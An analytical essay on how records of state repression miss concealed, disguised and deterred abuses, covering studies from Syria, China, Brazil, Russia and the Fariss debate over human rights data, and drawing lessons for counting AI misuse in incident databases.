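Total repression can rise or fall as repression becomes more targeted. In Syria, killings increased during outages, when the regime had the least access to its opponents' messages. A regime that replaced shelling with surveillance might kill fewer people but target a larger share of those it killed. Xu cites research on communist Bulgaria, where the security service replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted repression once it had more detailed information about citizens.

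In China, total repression probably rose. Targeted repression seems to have replaced welfare spending, and there was little everyday mass violence to replace. Recorded detentions increased, and nothing in Xu's data suggests that another form of repression fell by as much.

Governments that use targeted surveillance can also keep using indiscriminate violence. Iran already had its drones, cameras and reporting app when protests spread to all 31 provinces in the winter of 2025–26. Witnesses told the UN mission that security forces fired rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds in January. The authorities put the death toll at 3,117, one human rights organisation estimated more than 7,000, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it may have exceeded 30,000.

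The Syrian and Chinese studies are good evidence that the mix of abuses changes with what a state knows about its citizens. Neither measures how many precise events replace each broad one, the ratio G/F in the earlier formula. Without that ratio, the mix alone does not show whether total harm has grown.

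## Concealment and deterrence in records of repression

A government that knows whom to arrest must still decide whether to let the public know. Secret repression avoids alerting people to an organised opposition, but it takes money, expertise and control over the media. Titova and colleagues model this choice. They use the model to explain when a record of visible repression is misleading and to estimate what the record leaves out.

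### A model of open and secret repression

The model has three players: activists, a regime and the general public. The activists move first, deciding whether to organise and make demands by weighing what they could win against what they would suffer if the regime repressed them. Their success might benefit or harm the public, and they cannot be sure which. Titova and colleagues call the two kinds good and bad activists, and give Solidarity in Poland and the Mojahedin in Iran as examples.

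If activists organise, the regime learns which kind they are. It can then concede to their demands, repress them openly or repress them in secret. Conceding leaves the regime worse off, especially when the activists are bad. Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the regime, which varies with circumstances. The public sees concessions and open repression. If it sees neither, it cannot tell whether nobody organised or the regime secretly repressed those who did. The public then decides whether to protest. A protest succeeds only if organised activists exist and the regime has not already conceded.

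When repression is easy enough to hide, the regime secretly represses every group that organises, good or bad. The public hears nothing, thinks it less likely that a movement exists, and mostly stays at home.

When secrecy is too difficult, the regime openly represses all the bad activists and some of the good ones, and concedes to the rest. It doesn't openly repress everyone because the public would side with the victims too often. But if it conceded to every good group, people would assume that the victims of open repression were bad, and they would not protest. The regime could then repress good groups too.

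The figures below are invented. Each column covers 100 periods. Activists are equally likely to be good or bad, and they organise in 60 of the periods. The regime finds secrecy worthwhile in 40 per cent of those 60 periods in the first column and in 70 per cent in the second.

| | Secrecy is expensive | Secrecy is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody organises | 40 | 40 |
| Secret repression | 24 | 42 |
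| Open repression | 30 | 15 |
| Concession | 6 | 3 |
| All repression | 54 | 57 |

Open repression halves while total repression rises from 54 to 57. Most of the additional secret cases replace open ones, so they don't change the total. The other three replace concessions, which accounts for the increase.

For simplicity, the table keeps the number of quiet periods fixed. In the full model, this number changes because activists anticipate what the regime will do. Titova and colleagues ran simulations that allowed for this, and visible and total repression still moved in opposite directions. The same happened when they varied the public's cost of protesting instead of the regime's cost of secrecy. The simulations show that the reversal can happen but don't measure how often it does in real countries.

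### An index that includes hidden repression

Titova and colleagues use the model to derive an index of repression:

R = 1 − [(q − q′)/(1 − q)] × Pr(revealed repression)

Here q is the public's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the activists' success would be an improvement, and q′ is that belief after people have seen repression. Pr(revealed repression) is the probability that the public sees repression, in practice the share of days with a recorded incident. R is 0 if activists organise freely without repression and 1 if the regime represses or deters them all.

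Suppose q is 0.5, q′ is 0.4 and the probability of visible repression is 0.3. The belief has fallen by 0.1, and dividing that by 1 − q, or 0.5, gives 0.2. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.06, so R is 0.94.

The values behind the first column of the table help to explain the formula. The public sees 30 cases of open repression and believes that 40 per cent of the victims are good, which means 12 good groups and 18 bad ones. Good and bad groups are equally common, and the regime secretly represses both at the same rate, so there must have been 18 good groups that it did not repress in secret. It openly repressed 12 of them, so it conceded to the other six. The formula subtracts these six concessions from the 100 periods and counts the remaining 94 as repression or deterrence.

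In the model, R is one minus the probability of a concession, so the index cannot separate secret repression from deterrence. The 94 periods include 30 of open repression. R would be the same whether the other 64 were 24 of secret repression and 40 in which nobody organised, or four of secret repression and 60 in which nobody organised.

The index also counts every quiet period as a success for repression. Titova and colleagues assume that some group always has a grievance and would almost always organise if repression could not harm it. They cite research on social movements that describes discontent as always present. If nobody had demands in 20 of the 40 quiet periods, repression or deterrence would account for 74 of the 100 periods, not 94.

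The formula still holds if open repression brings sanctions on the regime, or if some secret repression leaks out, provided leaks are not too common. Titova and colleagues accept that the method fails if people's beliefs do not match what the regime actually does.

### Evidence from Brazil and Russia

Brazil's military regime censored openly. Newspapers sometimes printed poems or recipes where an article had been removed. But the regime hid its killings, burying victims in secret graves or throwing their bodies into the ocean. The full extent of the killings became known only when a National Truth Commission reported in 2014.

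Titova and colleagues compared the commission's yearly count of political killings with the share of submitted books by Brazilian authors that the censors banned. From 1964 to 1979 the correlation was −0.45, so years with more censorship tended to have fewer secret killings.

This is weak evidence for the model. With at most 16 data points, one for each year, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.06. A single policy change could also account for much of the pattern. According to a Brazilian press article that Titova and colleagues cite, book censorship was heavier under President Geisel, from 1974 to 1979, than in the harshest years of the dictatorship. More importantly, the model concerns a regime that chooses whether to reveal or hide its repression of the same people, while the Brazilian series compares book bans with murders of activists, which are different abuses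 with different victims.

For Russia, Titova and colleagues calculated the index for each month from 2020 to 2025. They took q from a monthly poll that asks people how far they approve of the opposition, run by VCIOM, a Russian polling organisation with links to the government. For visible repression, they used ACLED, a database of political violence drawn mostly from news reports. They counted the days in each month on which it recorded an attack, an abduction or excessive force by the state against civilians.

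Visible repression tended to increase over the six years, much as it did in the ratings of Freedom House and V-Dem, an academic project that surveys country experts. R stayed close to 1 throughout. Titova and colleagues suggest that Russia may have been about as repressive in 2020 as in 2024, with more of the repression hidden in 2020. They present the exercise as a proof of concept, not a finding about Russia.

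The result provides little information about Russia because the formula gives a value near 1 in almost any month. If approval of the opposition falls from 30 to 27 per cent and repression is visible on 40 per cent of days, R is 0.98. Even if approval collapsed to zero within the month, R would fall only to 0.83. If approval does not change, R is exactly 1, and if approval rises, the formula gives a number above 1, which the researchers cap at 1. A month with no recorded repression also scores 1. A tolerant country would therefore score 1 too, so the index is useful only where there is already good reason to think the regime represses people.

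With opinion held constant, more visible repression always lowers R, because the formula treats it as a sign that the regime also makes more concessions. The index assumes a relationship between visible and total repression, so it cannot test whether they move in opposite directions.

A second index, R_G, covers only activists whose success would benefit the public. It replaces the 1 at the start of the formula with q, so in the worked case it is 0.44. R_G declined in Russia over the period, and Titova and colleagues think the public may have come to see more of the regime's targets as deserving repression. But since the amount subtracted from q was tiny, R_G mostly reflects the approval rating.

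The poll measures approval of "the opposition", which is different from believing that its success would improve the country, and people may hide their views from a pollster with official links. Titova and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that Russians and others lie to pollsters less than many assume. Even if people answer honestly, the method attributes any change in approval during a month to the repression they saw that month, although a rise in food prices or news from the war in Ukraine could also change opinions.

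### Charging dissidents with ordinary crimes

A government can also arrest an opponent openly and present the arrest as ordinary law enforcement. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu studied dissidents whom governments charged with offences unrelated to politics. In 2020, for instance, a Chinese court sentenced the property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang, a longtime critic of the government, to 18 years for corruption. Such a case appears in the court records, but a monitor who counts prosecutions for political crimes will miss it.

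In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,065 people in China, mostly from cities. Everyone read about an unnamed public figure who had criticised the government online. One of the four versions didn't mention punishment. In the other three, the critic received three years in prison for spreading harmful information, for soliciting prostitutes and group licentiousness, or for tax evasion. Because the versions were assigned at random and the prison term was the same, differences between the punished groups should come from the charge.

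People who read about charges of prostitution or tax evasion supported the critic less than those who read about charges involving harmful information. They thought the arrest more reasonable, rated the critic as less moral, and were less willing to express solidarity on social media. Most respondents did not doubt the charges, and 89 per cent leaned towards thinking the critic guilty.

Pan and colleagues then studied a real crackdown. They identified 28 online critics whom the Chinese authorities arrested around 2013, 11 on non-political charges and 17 on political ones, and collected 13.7 million posts about them from the social media platform Weibo. They used a language model to sort the posts by attitude, with neutral as one of the categories.

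| | Supportive before arrest | Supportive after | Hostile before | Hostile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-political charge | 40% | 28% | 16% | 51% |
| Political charge | 42% | 58% | 21% | 19% |

These figures are less conclusive than the experiment because the government did not choose the charges at random. Critics with larger followings were more likely to face non-political charges. Censors may also have deleted some posts before the data provider could save them. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Pan and colleagues put two men accused of "profiteering from spreading rumors" in the non-political group, though another researcher might call that a charge about speech.

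The study explains why a government would want to disguise repression, but not how often governments switch to doing so. The Chinese authorities used both political and non-political charges in the same crackdown. Pan and colleagues expect this mixture to persist, because a credible criminal case takes time to build and a political charge is useful as a warning to others. They also argue that disguising repression works only where people trust the courts.

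Disguised charges are hard to count even for someone who knows about them. Pan and colleagues argue that governments prefer real offences, since an invented one can damage the state's legitimacy if someone proves it false, for instance with security camera footage. In China many business owners break tax rules and officials enforce them unevenly, so a dissident may be guilty of tax evasion and still be in prison only because of politics. To detect this in the records, a monitor would have to compare how often critics and similar non-critics face the same charge.

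The Weibo posts also raise a problem for the Russian index, whose formula is valid only if people think worse of activists after seeing the regime repress them. In the experiment, every charge, including the political one, reduced support for the critic, but on Weibo, support rose for critics with political charges. Both results can be right, because people who post about a dissident are not typical of the public. But if open repression makes the public more sympathetic, the formula has no valid solution.

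### Torture that leaves no marks

Interrogators can hide torture by choosing methods that leave no lasting marks, such as waterboarding. The Brazilian regime told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks", according to testimony that Titova and colleagues cite. Without scars to show a judge or a reporter, a victim may have only their own word against the officer's.

Courts are likely to affect which methods of torture a government chooses. Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018) argue in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions* that elections and courts give governments different reasons to hide torture. Governments usually torture people whom most voters fear, so a leader who answers only to voters has little need for secrecy. Independent judges also protect unpopular people, and a government that answers to them has more to lose if a prisoner appears in court with scars.

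They tested the argument on Amnesty International's torture allegations, separating torture that leaves scars from torture that does not. Their statistical model assumes that some torture goes unreported and lets the unreported share vary between countries and years. *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?*, a Political Violence at a Glance article about an earlier version, reports the main results: countries with independent courts had less scarring torture and more torture without marks, while the reverse was true of countries with free elections.

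Better reporting in countries with strong courts could explain part of this, since Amnesty will hear of more cases if victims there are readier to complain. But a general improvement in reporting should also have raised the number of scarring allegations, and that number was lower. Scarring torture may still be well documented everywhere, while victims of other methods come forward only where judges might believe them. In that case, courts would reduce scarring torture without increasing the hidden kind. The model's correction for unreported cases helps only if its assumptions about reporting are right.

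Evidence from Peru's civil war is less clear. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *What Peru's Civil War Reveals About Torture During Armed Conflict* describes research on individual incidents. The police were the least likely to use methods that left permanent marks, and the Maoist rebels of Shining Path were the most likely. This fits the idea that people who answer to courts and journalists avoid leaving evidence, but the article calls the support mixed. It also reports that torture varied with the situation more than theories that organisations use consistent methods would suggest.

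International criticism can have a similar effect. When United Nations human rights bodies criticise a government for one kind of physical abuse, such as torture or political killing, that abuse tends to decline while others increase. A campaign that tracked only the abuse it had criticised would look more successful than it was. But the evidence is only correlational. The UN tends to criticise governments whose behaviour is already getting worse, and the criticism may lead monitors to look harder or to class more acts as abuse. Governments may also reduce the abuses they find easiest to stop, without planning to replace them.

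Together, the studies of torture provide better evidence that abusers choose methods according to who is watching than the Brazilian correlation does. They do not establish how many hidden abuses replace each visible one.

### When fear prevents the event

Someone may eventually uncover a secret killing, as the Brazilian commission did, but deterrence leaves no crackdown to uncover because the protest that the police would have put down never takes place.

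In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, Ritter and Conrad (2016) note that political scientists had long believed governments respond to protest with repression, but found surprisingly little support for this in the data. One reason is that each side anticipates the other. Governments ban assemblies, impose curfews and arrest leaders before a protest begins, and people who expect violence may stay at home even without such measures. Somebody could record a curfew or an arrest, but not a decision to stay at home. Ritter and Conrad cite earlier theoretical work by Ritter, which concludes that protest and repression should both be rarest where each side expects repression to be severe.

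People who protest despite curfews and arrests have already shown that they are hard to frighten, so a government may doubt that more force will work and may offer concessions instead. Where the government has taken no preventive measures, the crowd includes less determined people, and force seems more likely to work. Ritter and Conrad therefore expected protest to trigger repression mainly in countries that do little to prevent protest.

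To test this, they needed changes in protest that were unrelated to expected repression, so they used rain. A downpour keeps some would-be protesters at home, but police officers follow orders in any weather. If rain affects repression only by affecting protest, researchers can use it as what statisticians call an instrumental variable, to isolate the effect of protest on repression.

Ritter and Conrad combined daily rainfall data with news reports of protests, riots and strikes in 1,159 African provinces from 1990 to 2012. In a 2024 correction, where Conrad appears under the name Monroe, they fixed errors in two of the original measures, which barely changed the results (Ritter and Monroe 2024). The corrected estimates below are the number of additional repressive responses for each additional act of dissent.

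| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All African provinces, without the rain method | 0.233 |
| African non-democracies, with the rain method | 0.002 |
| African democracies, with the rain method | 0.271 |
| United States, 1974–1995, with the rain method | 0.297 |

In democracies, roughly one in four additional acts of dissent led to a repressive response. Non-democracies showed no detectable effect, although the uncertainty allows for one of up to about 0.11. Comparing only recorded protests and recorded repression would have hidden this difference. It might also have suggested that governments that respond less often are more tolerant, when they may have acted earlier.

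The study has two important weaknesses. First, it never measures preventive repression, and assumes that non-democracies use more of it because voters and courts do less to restrain them. Other differences between democracies and non-democracies could explain the result. Second, the rain results are not what we would expect if rain simply kept people at home. The study measured rain both as the amount on a given day and as that day's share of the year's total. In African non-democracies, dissent fell with the daily amount and rose with the share. In African democracies and the United States, both relationships were reversed.

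New technology may make deterrence more important. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2020) presents a model in which technology makes it easier both for opponents to organise and for a government to stop them. The government has reason to work harder at prevention when its opponents put in more effort, but the opponents have reason to put in less when the government works harder, because they are less likely to succeed. In the model, technological progress therefore leads to more preventive repression and makes the government more likely to stop a movement before it starts, even though organising has also become easier.

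Dragu and Lupu predict from theory that if governments get better at preventing protests, they will have fewer protesters to shoot or arrest. Human rights records may then show fewer of the most visible abuses without any improvement in how governments treat their opponents. A fall in killings is still welcome, whatever its cause.

### Which parts apply to AI misuse

The arguments about concealment and deterrence apply directly when a government uses AI against its opponents, but only some of them apply to fraud, fake sexual images and other abuse by private individuals.

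Easier secrecy does have the same effect on AI misuse. Suppose a teenager wants to make a fake nude of a classmate but knows that an online image service keeps a record of requests. If he can run a downloaded model on his own computer, no company sees what he asks for. Some people who switch to a downloaded model would have used the online service anyway, so their abuse only becomes harder to see. Others would have been too afraid to make the image at all. Their images add to total harm, as did the three concessions in the table that turned into secret repression. Meanwhile, the online service would record fewer attempts, and its operators might conclude that their safeguards had worked.

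Police may file a call made with a cloned voice as ordinary telephone fraud, just as a court may record a dissident as a tax evader. The case then appears in official statistics but not in counts of AI incidents. The mislabelling may be unintentional, since neither the victim nor the police may realise that the voice was artificial. A monitor who sees AI fraud decline should therefore check whether telephone fraud in general has increased. When a company blocks one kind of misuse, the monitor should also check whether users have moved to another kind or to another company's product.

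Deterrence is harder to interpret for AI-enabled harms than for repression, because it can affect either perpetrators or potential victims. A fraudster who expects to be caught may give up, and a student who fears fake nudes may delete her photographs. Both decisions reduce recorded incidents, but only the first means that protection has worked.

The index R has no equivalent for fraud. It depends on an audience whose opinion of the victims changes when it sees them repressed, and pollsters can measure that opinion. It also depends on a regime that sometimes concedes in public, because the rest can't be calculated without those concessions, and fraudsters make none. A survey could measure whether a widely reported scam made people more cautious, and by how much, but not how many other scams stayed hidden. The model also describes one regime with one set of aims, whereas thousands of unconnected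 fraudsters have different skills and take different risks. Estimating hidden fraud requires evidence about the frauds themselves, such as what victims tell interviewers or what companies find in their own records.

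## The dispute over changing standards in human rights data

Like abusers, the organisations that monitor them change their methods over time. They find new places to look and change what they class as abuse, so their records may show no improvement even though conditions are getting better. Political scientists have argued since the early 2010s about whether this happened to the most widely used data on repression.

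### Thirty-five years without improvement

Research that compares repression across countries relies heavily on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Academics turn these reports into scores. The Political Terror Scale grades each country from 1 to 5, where 5 means widespread abuse. CIRI, a dataset named after its founders David Cingranelli and David Richards, has separate scores for torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and unlawful killings by the state. For each, a country scores 0 if the abuse is frequent and 2 if there is none.

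On both measures, the world average barely changed between the late 1970s and 2010. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, doubted that this was accurate, because many countries had become democracies in those years and human rights norms had spread.

Two other political scientists, Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink, had already described what they called the "human rights information paradox". As activists get better at collecting accounts of abuse, the record grows, and a government can look worse without having changed its behaviour. Such changes in the record are known as information effects.

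Fariss added a broader idea, the *standard of accountability*, which means what monitors look for and what they class as abuse at a given time. He argues that this standard has become stricter because monitors look harder, look in more places and class more acts as abuse.

Guatemala shows how this might work. The torture section of the State Department's report on the country grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. CIRI's coders recorded frequent torture in 1981, only some in 1991, and frequent torture again in 2001. Torture may have decreased and then increased again, but the coders may also have given the harsher score in 2001 because they had far more detail to read.

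Local human rights groups have multiplied, especially since the Cold War, and both Amnesty and the State Department use their findings, so monitors can look in more places. Amnesty also covers a wider range of abuses than it did in the 1960s and 1970s, when it concentrated on political prisoners. It did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents were already abducting opponents there. Courts have become stricter too. In a 1999 case against France, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once called "inhuman and degrading treatment" might count as torture in future.

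Haschke and Arnon, in *What bias?* (2020), object that researchers have conflated several kinds of bias. They separate information effects from changing standards, and both from organisational bias, which comes from a monitor's own interests, as when a government department understates an ally's abuses. If a new local group reports police beatings that nobody would have heard about in 1980, the detection probability has risen. If people knew about the beatings in 1980 but only later called them torture, the definition has changed. A researcher who rereads the 1980 reports may be able to correct for the change of definition, but will not find beatings that the reports never mentioned.

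### How the model separates conduct from standards

Fariss tried to measure the change with a latent variable model, which infers an unobserved quantity from several imperfect indicators. That quantity, θ (theta), is a government's respect for people's physical safety in a given year. A higher θ means less abuse.

He used 13 indicators covering 1949 to 2010. Eight come from human rights monitors' documents, mainly the annual reports, and include the CIRI and Political Terror Scale scores. The other five record whether a country had an extreme event in a given year. Four of these cover genocide and other mass repression or killing by governments, and the fifth covers political executions.

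In simplified form, the chance that a country gets CIRI's worst torture score is

Pr(frequent torture) = F(αₜ − βθ)

F is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The number β measures how closely the score follows θ. The threshold αₜ represents the standard of accountability in year t. If monitors become stricter, αₜ rises, and a government whose conduct has not changed is more likely to get the worst score.

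The equation for a record of mass killing is similar:

Pr(mass killing) = F(a − bθ)

Here the threshold a has no subscript t, because Fariss assumes that it stays the same every year. He assumes this because the compilers of these records correct earlier years when new evidence appears, whereas nobody revises an old annual report, and because mass killings are easier to identify than torture.

The following figures are invented.

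| | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with the worst torture score | 50% | 50% |
| Governments with a recorded mass killing | 12% | 2% |

Let β be 1, b be 2 and a be −2, and suppose for simplicity that all governments have the same θ. The 1980 figures fit θ = 0 and αₜ = 0, because F(0) is 50 per cent and F(−2) is about 12 per cent. By 2010 mass killing has fallen to 2 per cent, or F(−4), so θ must have risen to 1. That improvement should have reduced the share with the worst torture score to 27 per cent. Since the share is still 50 per cent, αₜ must have risen to 1 as well. In the model, therefore, torture scores stayed flat because governments improved while monitors became stricter.

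Fariss found broadly this pattern in the real data. Average respect for physical safety was lowest in the 1970s and then improved. Thresholds became stricter for six of the eight indicators based on monitors' documents. One exception was CIRI's score for political imprisonment, which makes sense if Amnesty had been looking carefully for political prisoners from the beginning. The other was a torture dataset that covers only 1995 to 2005.

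He also compared his model with one in which every threshold stays fixed. His model scored 53,706 and the fixed version 55,027 on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better. Statisticians usually regard a gap of 5 or 10 as substantial. This is strong evidence that the relationship between the annual reports and the records of killing changed over time, but much weaker evidence of why, because the relationship would also change if governments replaced killing with other abuses.

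The choice of model affects conclusions about policy. In a model with fixed thresholds, countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture appeared to treat people worse than other countries, after adjusting for differences such as wealth and democracy. When the thresholds could change, they appeared to treat people slightly better. Fariss warns that neither comparison shows what the treaty caused, and the evidence for the positive association is fairly weak. But researchers had used the earlier, negative result to build theories about why abusive governments sign treaties.

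### What produces the upward trend?

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced all the data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers and ran Fariss's model again. They got the same upward trend.

When αₜ can change every year, a rise or fall in torture scores across all countries may reflect a change in either conduct or standards, and no one can tell which from the scores alone. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking countries within a year. Estimating the trend over time requires indicators with fixed thresholds, which in the 2014 model were the five records of extreme events.

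Cingranelli and Filippov's *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* goes further by projecting the scores to 2050, again with random numbers for lesser abuses. If mass killings followed the pattern of 2001 to 2010, human rights would appear to improve strongly. The pattern of the 1990s would also produce a steady improvement, and only a return to the pattern of the 1980s would stop it. The scores could therefore improve even if torture became far more common, as long as massacres stayed rare.

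In a *Supplementary Appendix* to his 2019 reply, Fariss denies that the model gives mass killing extra weight. For each indicator, he compared the average θ of countries in the best category with that of countries in the worst. The gaps were almost the same whether or not thresholds could change. This answers the criticism about weights, but it doesn't account for the results of the experiment with random numbers, because the trend depends on which thresholds are fixed.

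The criticism applies less to the newer version of his model. It has 16 indicators and also fixes the thresholds for political imprisonment and for the short torture dataset, because neither had shown any drift. CIRI's imprisonment scores improved over the period, so the upward trend no longer depends on extreme events alone.

Cingranelli and Filippov also proposed a model in which every threshold can change each year, including those for mass killing. It showed no improvement in human rights. Fariss replied that it could not have shown any, because a model without a fixed threshold has no common standard for comparing years and keeps the world average at zero. He then ran all three versions on the newer data. The last column gives the difference between the average θ before 1990 and the average from 1990 onwards, on a scale where 1 is roughly the typical difference between a country and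 the average.

| Model | Thresholds that can change | Improvement in average θ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant standard | None | 0.06 |
| Changing standard | Most of those based on monitors' reports | 0.46 |
| All varying | All | 0.05 |

Fariss is right that the last row gives no evidence about whether human rights improved. But the larger figure in the row above depends on his assumption about which indicators are stable, and more data of the same kind would not test that assumption.

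The two sides also disagree about whether mass killing belongs on the same scale as torture. Cingranelli and Filippov asked why a massacre in Myanmar should affect Denmark's score. Fariss answered that a scale places countries relative to one another, so the absence of massacres in Denmark is informative only because they happen elsewhere.

This answer leaves out that every country shares the same yearly thresholds. If massacres become rarer around the world, the estimated thresholds for the annual reports rise, and a country whose score has not changed gets a higher θ. Denmark can therefore appear to improve because governments elsewhere stopped massacring people. That is reasonable if monitors became stricter with everyone, including Denmark, but a mistake if those governments switched to other abuses.

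Both approaches give some strange results. Fariss's original scores rated the United States very poorly in 1953, partly because it had executed two Soviet spies that year. The additional indicators made its position less surprising. CIRI gave Sweden in 2011 the same torture score as Guatemala in 1983, when the army was massacring villagers in a civil war. Fariss adds that if the standard had not changed, we would have to believe that democracies have treated people steadily worse since the early 1980s.

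### Did the reports change, or the people who score them?

Cingranelli helped create CIRI, so he knows how its coders work and has a stake in its reliability. He and his co-authors doubt that the data have drifted much. Their paper, *A Brutality-Based Approach to Identifying State-Led Atrocities* (Cingranelli, Mark and colleagues, 2022), cites research by Cordell and others which found that the State Department's reports had changed in language and length for some rights but not for those concerning physical safety. That finding is hard to reconcile with the elevenfold growth of Guatemala's torture section, though one country may not be typical.

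Fariss argues that Amnesty and the State Department changed how they gather information and write their reports. He considers the coders' work reliable and does not claim that they became stricter. A coder who applies the same rule every year will still produce a misleading trend if the reports change.

The Political Terror Scale's team tested its own coders in 2016. It took about 200 State Department reports from 2005, removed anything that revealed the year, and mixed them with the reports for 2015. More than two thirds of the old reports got the same score as they had ten years earlier. Of the others, 38 got a milder score and 21 a harsher one, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance.

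The coders therefore do not seem to have become stricter between 2006 and 2016, although they might have earlier. The test supports Fariss's view that any drift in those years came from the reports. It cannot show that the reports drifted, because the coders would also have scored consistently if the monitors had never changed their standards.

### When governments give up mass killing for quieter methods

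Cingranelli and colleagues argue that governments have been replacing killing with abuses that are harder to see and easier to deny. Killing has become riskier for leaders since the Nuremberg trials because it may lead to prosecution, sanctions or the loss of aid. They cite Abouharb's finding that Russia killed far fewer people openly during the second Chechen war and made thousands disappear instead.

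Their own list counts an atrocity when a government kills at least 50 non-combatants in a year and widely uses torture, disappearances or political imprisonment. By this definition, atrocities became more common between 1981 and 2019, while lists based mainly on killing showed a decline. The number of governments that tortured people widely rose from 33 to 74.

These figures come from the same annual reports whose standards are in dispute, so some of the increase in torture may reflect stricter monitoring. New countries also entered the data after the Soviet Union broke up. On the same measure, the number of governments that killed widely rose from 25 to 34, which one would not expect if torture had simply replaced killing.

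Such a replacement would be a serious problem for Fariss's model, although this is an inference from the equations, not a result that he or his critics established. In the invented figures, recorded mass killing fell from 12 to 2 per cent, while the share of governments with the worst torture score stayed at 50 per cent. In one possible scenario behind these figures, monitors kept exactly the same standards, while governments gave up massacres, made their opponents disappear in small numbers, and remained as repressive overall as before.

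The table would look the same, so the model would still estimate that θ had risen from 0 to 1 and that monitors had become stricter. But θ would have stayed at 0, and only the threshold a would have changed, falling from −2 to −4 because governments with the same θ had become less likely to choose mass killing. The model cannot detect this because it holds a fixed. Its estimates would show a shift from broad to precise harm as an improvement in human rights, and the torture that monitors continued to record as the result of stricter monitoring.

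Fariss knew that governments substitute one abuse for another, and mentions that officials in the Philippines began to make opponents disappear to avoid scrutiny of other violations. He also ran versions of the model in which different abuses in the same country and year could be related in ways that θ did not explain, and found the same trend. Those versions address links between abuses within a year, but not a gradual worldwide move away from mass killing, which would change what can be inferred about other abuses from the absence of killing.

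Fariss notes that CIRI's disappearance scores improved between 1981 and 2011. This also counts against a worldwide switch by governments from massacres to disappearances, which should have made the scores worse unless the disappearances were well hidden.

A government that stops massacring people may have improved even if it imprisons more of them. The data on repression support the claim that mass killing became rarer more strongly than the claim that governments improved in every other respect.

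### The parallel dispute over democratic decline

Researchers on democracy have had a similar argument. Expert ratings such as those of V-Dem show a decline in democracy around the world since the early 2010s. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at indicators that need little judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. One possible explanation for the difference is that the experts had become stricter or more pessimistic, much as Fariss believes human rights monitors did.

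Critics, including researchers from V-Dem, replied that such indicators miss the subtle methods that elected leaders now use. A president might not interfere with the voting while friendly businessmen buy the main television stations and tax inspectors harass the opposition's donors. The opposition would still run and might win 45 per cent of the vote, so the election results would not show what happened before polling day. Little and Meng had considered this possibility and could not rule it out, but they thought the existing evidence did not establish it.

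Election results may be an unreliable measure of democracy over time, even though two researchers will record the same figure, because leaders can choose methods of undermining democracy that affect the results less. Experts can take account of new methods, but when their ratings change, readers cannot easily tell whether leaders have changed their behaviour or the experts have changed their standards. Agreement between the two kinds of measure would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

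### Keeping AI incident records comparable

Editors of AI incident databases face the same problem on a shorter timescale. Definitions they wrote before chatbots became common may not suit current harms, so some changes are unavoidable. When editors widen a definition, they can keep a second count under the old one. For instance, if they start to include fake nudes that circulated only in a private group chat, they can also publish a count that leaves those cases out.

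Editors can also apply the new rules to old cases. Suppose they accepted 200 of 500 submissions in 2024 and 360 of 600 in 2026, so the count rose by 80 per cent. If they judge the 2024 submissions again under the 2026 rules and accept 300, the rise is only 20 per cent. Hiding the dates and mixing old submissions with new ones, as the Political Terror Scale's team did, would help prevent editors from adjusting their judgements to fit the year.

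Re-coding works only if the database keeps the submissions it rejects. Editors who can review only accepted cases may find some that no longer qualify, but they cannot find those that a wider definition would have added. Re-coding also cannot recover a scam that nobody submitted in 2024. It corrects for changing definitions but not for information effects, so part of the remaining 20 per cent could still come from journalists who had learned to recognise AI fraud.

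To correct for information effects, editors need something stable to compare their counts with. Researchers can count a highly visible harm, such as fake celebrity advertisements on public social media, in the same way every year, but it becomes a misleading indicator if perpetrators change their methods. If fraudsters abandoned the advertisements for phone calls with cloned voices, an analyst who used the advertisements as the fixed indicator would wrongly conclude that fraud had fallen and that any rise in complaints came from better reporting. A switch from massacres to disappearances could cause the same error in the human rights data.

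A better comparison would be a measure that counts the harm however the abuser caused it. For fraud, that might be the total that bank customers lose to impersonators, because the money leaves the account whether the victim saw an advertisement or answered a call. This total would miss victims who never tell their bank, and it would include many scams that involve no AI. But it could still show that losses were rising while the database recorded fewer AI scams, which would be a good reason to doubt that AI scams had really fallen.

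## What AI incident databases record and miss

The AI Incident Database and the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both rely mainly on news reports. They differ in how they find those reports and in how they decide whether two reports concern the same event, and both choices affect their totals.

### How entries get into the two databases

Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read about an incident, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search foreign news. Human editors then check that the submission describes a distinct incident.

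The number of new entries depends partly on how much time the few regular contributors have. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026, and Atherton's later roundup listed 148 for May to July. Entries rose by 37 per cent, but an entry added in June may describe something that happened years earlier.

Editors also have to decide how many incidents a story contains. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could enter this as one incident or as one per family. The database's staff have proposed recording repeated failures of the same system as "variants" of a known incident. Grouping saves work but can hide growth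 in precise harm, because the count stays at one even if the voice-clone calls under a single entry grow from 50 to 500.

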